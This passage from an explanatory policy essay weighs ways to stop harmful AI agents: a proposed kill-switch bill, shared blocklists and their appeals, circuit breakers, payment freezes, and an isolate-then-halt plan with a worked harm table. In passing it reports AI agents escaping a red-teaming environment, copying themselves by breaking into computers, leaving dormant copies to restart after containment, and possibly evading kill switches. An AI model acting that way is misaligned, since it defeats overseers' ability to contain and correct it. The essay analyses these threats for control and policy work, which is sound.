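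The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives these rights only to the company, so a hospital that depended on the model could not appeal. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the worry that shutdown orders would disrupt businesses that rely on the affected models. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider whether companies should be able to switch such users to a backup or an earlier version.

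An order under the bill would halt an agent that the company runs itself, but it would only isolate a customer's agent from one supplier. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several providers, so an order to one would have done little. The bill would do even less about an agent that runs its own copy of a public model.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI had not released the main model involved. But the bill defines red-teaming (searching for flaws by simulated attack) as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents got out.

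The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### When a shared blocklist is wrong

No law of this kind governs blocklists, the main tool of isolation. One false entry can shut an honest agent out of most of the network, and the people who compile the list may never hear about it.

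Administrators in the Fediverse have several years' experience with this problem. For *Fediverse Blocklists*, Gehl interviewed people who maintain shared lists of servers to block. These lists don't explain their entries or distinguish rude servers from dangerous ones, and copies can spread without anyone checking them. Jaz-Michael King, whose nonprofit IFTAS publishes one, told Gehl that "blocklists are a terrible tool", but that administrators have few other tools.

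The maintainers have found partial remedies. IFTAS publishes its criteria and a log of changes. The Bad Space list rates each server by the share of ten sources that block it, so administrators can choose how much agreement they require. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the sources copy one another. In the alarm example, four copies of a single alarm still leave only an 8% chance that the agent is harmful.

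Appeals are harder. The Bad Space interviews the administrator of a blocked server and then votes. Oliphant, who maintains another list, says a server can improve its standing by making amends with the administrators who blocked it, but that few try. IFTAS is developing automatic removal, but it would work only for administrators who subscribe to updates. Anyone who downloaded the list as a file would keep the old entry.

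A fair list of agents would need to go further:

- Each entry should give the accusation, the evidence and the date. Someone other than the accuser should decide the appeal.
- An agent without a known owner needs a way to appeal. It could prove that it controls the listed address by signing a message with its private key.
- Entries should expire unless somebody renews them with evidence, and every service that uses the list should check for removals.
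- A decision should come before a typical honest agent runs out of money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* acknowledges that named arbitrators could settle disputes "only at human speed", so the agent may need limited access while it waits.
- A false accusation should cost the accuser something, such as a deposit.

Even a careful list may hurt honest agents more than harmful ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that an agent can escape a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. A fraudulent seller loses almost nothing this way, but an honest agent would lose years of good reviews.

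### Which abilities to build

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes tiered circuit breakers for markets in which agents trade. Automated monitors would watch for warning signs such as a sudden jump in transactions. The mildest response would raise transaction costs or limit how fast particular agents could act, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity. The market would reopen fully once overseers had understood the event and, if necessary, contained it.

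This approach works well when the facts are uncertain, because a mild response to a false alarm does little harm. It also suits accidental loss of control, for which Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers. Breaking the link between the systems ends such an incident, as it would have for the two agents that kept answering each other's messages. Against an AI system that adapts to each countermeasure, Gruetzemacher recommends planned escalation.

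But Tomašev and colleagues have in mind a controlled market that registers every agent and ties it to a legal owner. In an open network, nobody can pause the whole market, although an exchange or a payment facilitator could install its own circuit breaker.

Hetzscholdt, in a post that credits its text to Claude, argues that nobody should rely on a single off-switch and that access to each critical resource should be separately revocable. If each of six suppliers has an independent 50% chance of cutting off a harmful agent, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds. But an honest agent faces the same six suppliers. If each has an independent 2% chance per year of wrongly refusing it, the agent has an 11% chance of losing something it needs that year.

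A third approach targets the agent's money. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes suspending a harmful agent's payments and confiscating its deposit, with a separate body judging the case. Tomašev and colleagues would also require a deposit before an agent could take on high-stakes tasks. This would make it harder for an agent to start again with a new, free wallet, since it would need another deposit. Freezing the money during an investigation requires less evidence than confiscating it, because a freeze is reversible. Neither measure affects an agent that runs on stolen computers and never pays a deposit. The design in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* relies on the token of the foundation its author works for, so the author has a commercial interest in the idea.

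Supporters of a guaranteed halt want companies to build the ability to stop an agent before they need it. Lieu and Moran's bill takes this approach, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches in September, according to Hall. Their best argument is that refusing to deal with an agent can't end harm it causes on its own. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security went further and proposed AI chips that would not run without a valid licence. DW objects that the bill would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, and reports concerns that AI models may learn to get around a kill switch. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that it is misleading to picture so many connected technologies as having a single switch.

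The best investment depends on who controls the machines. Better isolation will help sooner against an agent with no known owner, because banks, hosts and platforms can already refuse to serve it and mainly need reliable warnings and a way to correct mistakes. A guaranteed halt is most useful at AI companies and large cloud providers, where one decision can stop many agents and a mistaken pause is easy to undo. Both isolation and halting need a plan for their use. Legal scholar Eran Kahana told Hall that companies without the right policies have "no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

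### Isolating first and halting later

A common compromise is to isolate a suspicious agent immediately, investigate, and then either halt it or let it back in. Whether this works depends on how quickly the harm happens.

In the earlier example, the agent would do 10 units of harm, and isolation would prevent only a tenth of it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent is harmful, and investigators need two days to find out for certain. The table gives the average loss if the harm is spread evenly over ten days and if it all happens in the first two.

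| Plan | Harm over ten days | Harm in the first two days |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Isolate and never halt | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Halt immediately | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Isolate, investigate for two days, then halt or release | 1.6 | 7.4 |

When the harm is slow, the compromise is easily the best plan, mainly because investigators avoid halting a harmless agent. The isolation itself does very little. When the harm is fast, the investigation ends after the damage is done, so the compromise is no better than never halting.

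The delay is most dangerous with an agent that copies itself by breaking into computers. A two-day investigation would last about 18 times as long as Palisade's model took to spread through three more machines. By the end of it, stopping the agent could require a worldwide search instead of switching off one machine.

Waiting can be just as harmful when an agent has broken into a hospital or a power station and could endanger lives at any moment. The same is true of an agent on its own hardware that is about to finish designing a weapon, since it could release the design in a single message. In these cases, anyone who can lawfully halt the agent should do so on much weaker evidence than usual, preferably by pausing it so that a mistake is easy to correct.

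The compromise may also fail against an agent that expects to be stopped. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI system could leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when people relax the containment. If isolation would prompt an agent to do this, investigators close to finding its machine might do better not to alert it until they can isolate and halt it at the same moment. Its victims would keep losing money in the meantime, so waiting is hard to justify unless the halt is only hours away.
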